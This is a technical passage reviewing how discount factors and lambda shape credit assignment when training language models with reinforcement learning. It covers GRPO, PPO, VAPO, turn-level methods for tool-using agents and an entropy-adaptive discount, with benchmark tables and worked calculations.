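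The discounted and undiscounted runs matched in accuracy partly because of how the researchers chose γ. They considered only discounted runs whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's, then picked the one with the shortest answers. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy. The answers were also short for reasoning models, with limits that ranged from 786 to 4,096 tokens.

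GRPO can make even a tiny discount matter because it divides differences in reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four correct answers to an easy question take 200, 250, 300 and 350 tokens. At γ = 0.9999 their rewards differ by less than 0.02, but the shortest answer's advantage is between 1.3 and 1.4, as it is at γ = 0.999. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness affects the advantages much more than length does. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on questions the model already answers reliably.

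### Abandoning lines of thought

A discount that acts token by token can do more harm. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO, after first teaching it to imitate another model's long reasoning. They used one discount for a correctness reward at the end and another for a penalty on repeated passages:

A = Σ (γ_c^k · correctness reward + γ_p^k · repetition penalty) − V(s)

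The sum runs over all later tokens, and k is the distance to each. The repetition penalty is applied at the repeated tokens, so a lower γ_p keeps its effect close to the repeated passage.

| Correctness discount, γ_c | Repetition discount, γ_p | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
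| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

With a discount factor of 0.99 on the correctness reward, the model performed worse on all four benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. With a factor of 0.999, it was still worse on three. But a factor of 0.999 on the repetition reward gave the best result on three benchmarks, so the two rewards needed different horizons.

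Lowering the correctness discount also changed how the model reasoned. It wrote "alternatively," more often and gave up on approaches that did not soon lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model undervalued intermediate steps because only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward. At γ = 0.99, a useful step 500 tokens before the end gets 0.7% of the reward.

In the method of Yeo and colleagues, with 2,000 reasoning tokens and γ = 0.999, the first token gets about 13.5% of the correctness reward and the last gets all of it, so early steps have less influence on learning than late ones. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by applying one factor to the whole answer, which in the same example multiplies the reward by 0.135 for every token.

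Token-by-token discounting also weakened a penalty meant to control length. The model lost 10 points if it reached the limit of 14,336 tokens, but at γ = 0.999 that penalty is worth only about 0.000006 points at the first token. Discounting thus favors short correct answers, but it also removes much of the penalty's effect on early tokens.

### Whether to raise γ gradually

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, argue against using a rising schedule for language models. They start from TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that guarantees improvement if each update changes the policy only slightly. The largest change its theory allows, measured as the share of probability that moves between actions in any state, is

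(1 − γ) / 8γ

This is zero at γ = 1, so the guarantee permits no learning. Li and colleagues reject one possible fix, training with a lower γ and gradually raising it to 1, because language-model rewards tend to be all-or-nothing and arrive at the end, where discounting weakens them most. They add that changing γ would shift the scale of the rewards and make training less stable. They support neither argument with an experiment.

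Whether the first objection holds depends on γ and the length of the answer. Yeo and colleagues' results support it for long reasoning with γ at 0.99 and 0.999. But Ayoub and colleagues trained successfully with a discounted, all-or-nothing correctness reward, so a γ below 1 does not necessarily destroy the signal.

The second objection is stronger for agents with a critic. For a correct 2,000-token answer, raising γ from 0.999 to 1 multiplies the value at the start by 7.4, while raising γ from 0.9999 to 1 multiplies that value by only 1.2. In both cases, the critic has to be trained to fit the new values. GRPO has no critic, and its division by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale that affects all the answers in a group equally.

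The formula for the allowed change is a better reason to doubt that a schedule for γ could save the guarantee. At γ = 0.9999, which keeps most of the reward for a 2,000-token answer, an update could shift only about 0.001% of the probability. A γ low enough to allow useful updates would discount the reward to almost nothing.

A rising schedule is also less useful here than in Atari, where a low initial γ limited the errors that DQN passed from one value estimate to the next. GRPO makes no value estimates, and PPO with λ = 1 does not bootstrap. Starting with a low γ could be harmful, since Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model pushed too quickly towards brevity may stop early and forget how to reason. They suggest first using long reasoning to find solutions and then compressing it, which would mean lowering γ during training.

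A direct comparison of fixed, rising and falling discounts is still needed. Yang and colleagues, including François-Lavet, who helped design the DQN schedule, note that researchers have yet to apply adaptive schedules systematically to language models.

### Setting the reach of rewards with λ

With γ = 1, λ alone determines how much weight an observed reward has in the advantages of earlier tokens. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the TD error at the end of an answer has a weight of 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier. Almost all the credit for tokens that far from the end must therefore come through the critic.

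*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, addresses this by using different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic learns with λ = 1, so its targets contain the actual final reward and no bootstrapped estimates. For the policy, λ depends on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The horizon for observed rewards, 1/(1 − λ), is then αl, a fixed fraction of the answer's length. If α is 0.05, a 200-token answer has a λ of 0.9 and a horizon of 10 tokens, while a 2,000-token answer has a λ of 0.99 and a horizon of 100 tokens.

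Unlike a lower γ, this does not penalize long answers if the critic is accurate. But it still depends on the critic, because with α = 0.05, a token halfway through an answer of any length gets less than 0.01% of its credit directly from the final reward. *VAPO* therefore also trains the critic on complete answers before the policy starts to learn.

The full method scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. It combines seven changes, including the separate λ for the critic and the length-adaptive λ for the policy, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting λ.

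### Discounting by the turn

A language model that uses tools works in turns, writing a command, reading the result and then writing another. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each turn as one step and argues that values are harder to learn when every token is a step. This choice also means that γ is applied once per turn instead of once per token. At γ = 0.95, a reward keeps 36% of its weight after 20 turns with turn-level steps, but only 0.6% after 100 tokens with token-level steps.

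*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each turn its own reward and sums the discounted rewards from that turn to the end. It then normalizes these sums across all turns, which makes attempts of different lengths comparable.

Turn-level discounting can teach a model to finish a task in fewer turns. In *GEM* (2025), a small Qwen model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and pushed the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. *GEM* gives the optimum as log₂ 50, or about 5.6 turns.

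*GEM* describes this incentive as incompatible with GRPO, which gives every turn the same advantage. GRPO can still favor shorter attempts if the designer discounts the total reward once, as Ayoub and colleagues do, but it cannot give each turn its own discounted return.

On harder tasks, the same incentive can make a model stop too soon. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across several apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. After every turn, their method reruns the tests that define success and rewards any increase in the share of tests passed. A turn that undoes progress gets a negative reward, and one that only looks up information gets none.

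Ma and colleagues' method uses γ = 1. It gave better results than discounted versions at all three model sizes tested (4, 9 and 35 billion parameters). Discounting shortened the attempts, and the agents failed more of the hard tasks. Ma and colleagues also blame the default γ of 0.95 for the poor results of GiGPO, another method trained with the same progress rewards. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75% for plain GRPO.

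Their method subtracts the same average from the return of every turn in all attempts at a task, which may add to the damage. Suppose every attempt succeeds in 20 turns, and count only the final reward of 1. At γ = 0.95, the first turn's return is 0.38 and the last turn's is 1, with an average of 0.64. The first turn therefore gets an advantage of −0.26 and the last gets +0.36, even if both were equally necessary. At γ = 1, both get zero. A critic that estimated a separate value for each turn could remove this bias.

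In the guessing game, a preference for fewer turns does not conflict with success, because binary search is both the quickest and the most reliable way to find the number. In AppWorld, however, an agent that stops early may leave part of the task undone.

### A discount that follows the model's uncertainty

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) proposes a discount that changes from token to token. It measures the model's uncertainty about the next token by the entropy H of its probabilities, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all tokens are equally likely. The discount at each token is

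γ = exp(−αH)

and a token's weight in training is the product of all the discounts up to and including its own. To save memory, the method estimates H from the 500 most likely tokens. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

If α is 0.1 and the scaled entropy averages 0.02, the weight falls to 37% after 500 tokens and 2% after 2,000. This works in the opposite direction from ordinary discounting, which shrinks a late reward when the agent evaluates an early action. Here the late tokens count for less, including those of the final answer, and the weight never recovers, even if the entropy later falls.

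Later text can also be a good guide for learning when entropy is high. The model may be choosing between two promising approaches, and the later text shows which one works. A useful control would lower the weights at a steady rate to the same average level, without measuring entropy. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from emphasizing early tokens rather than from responding to uncertainty.
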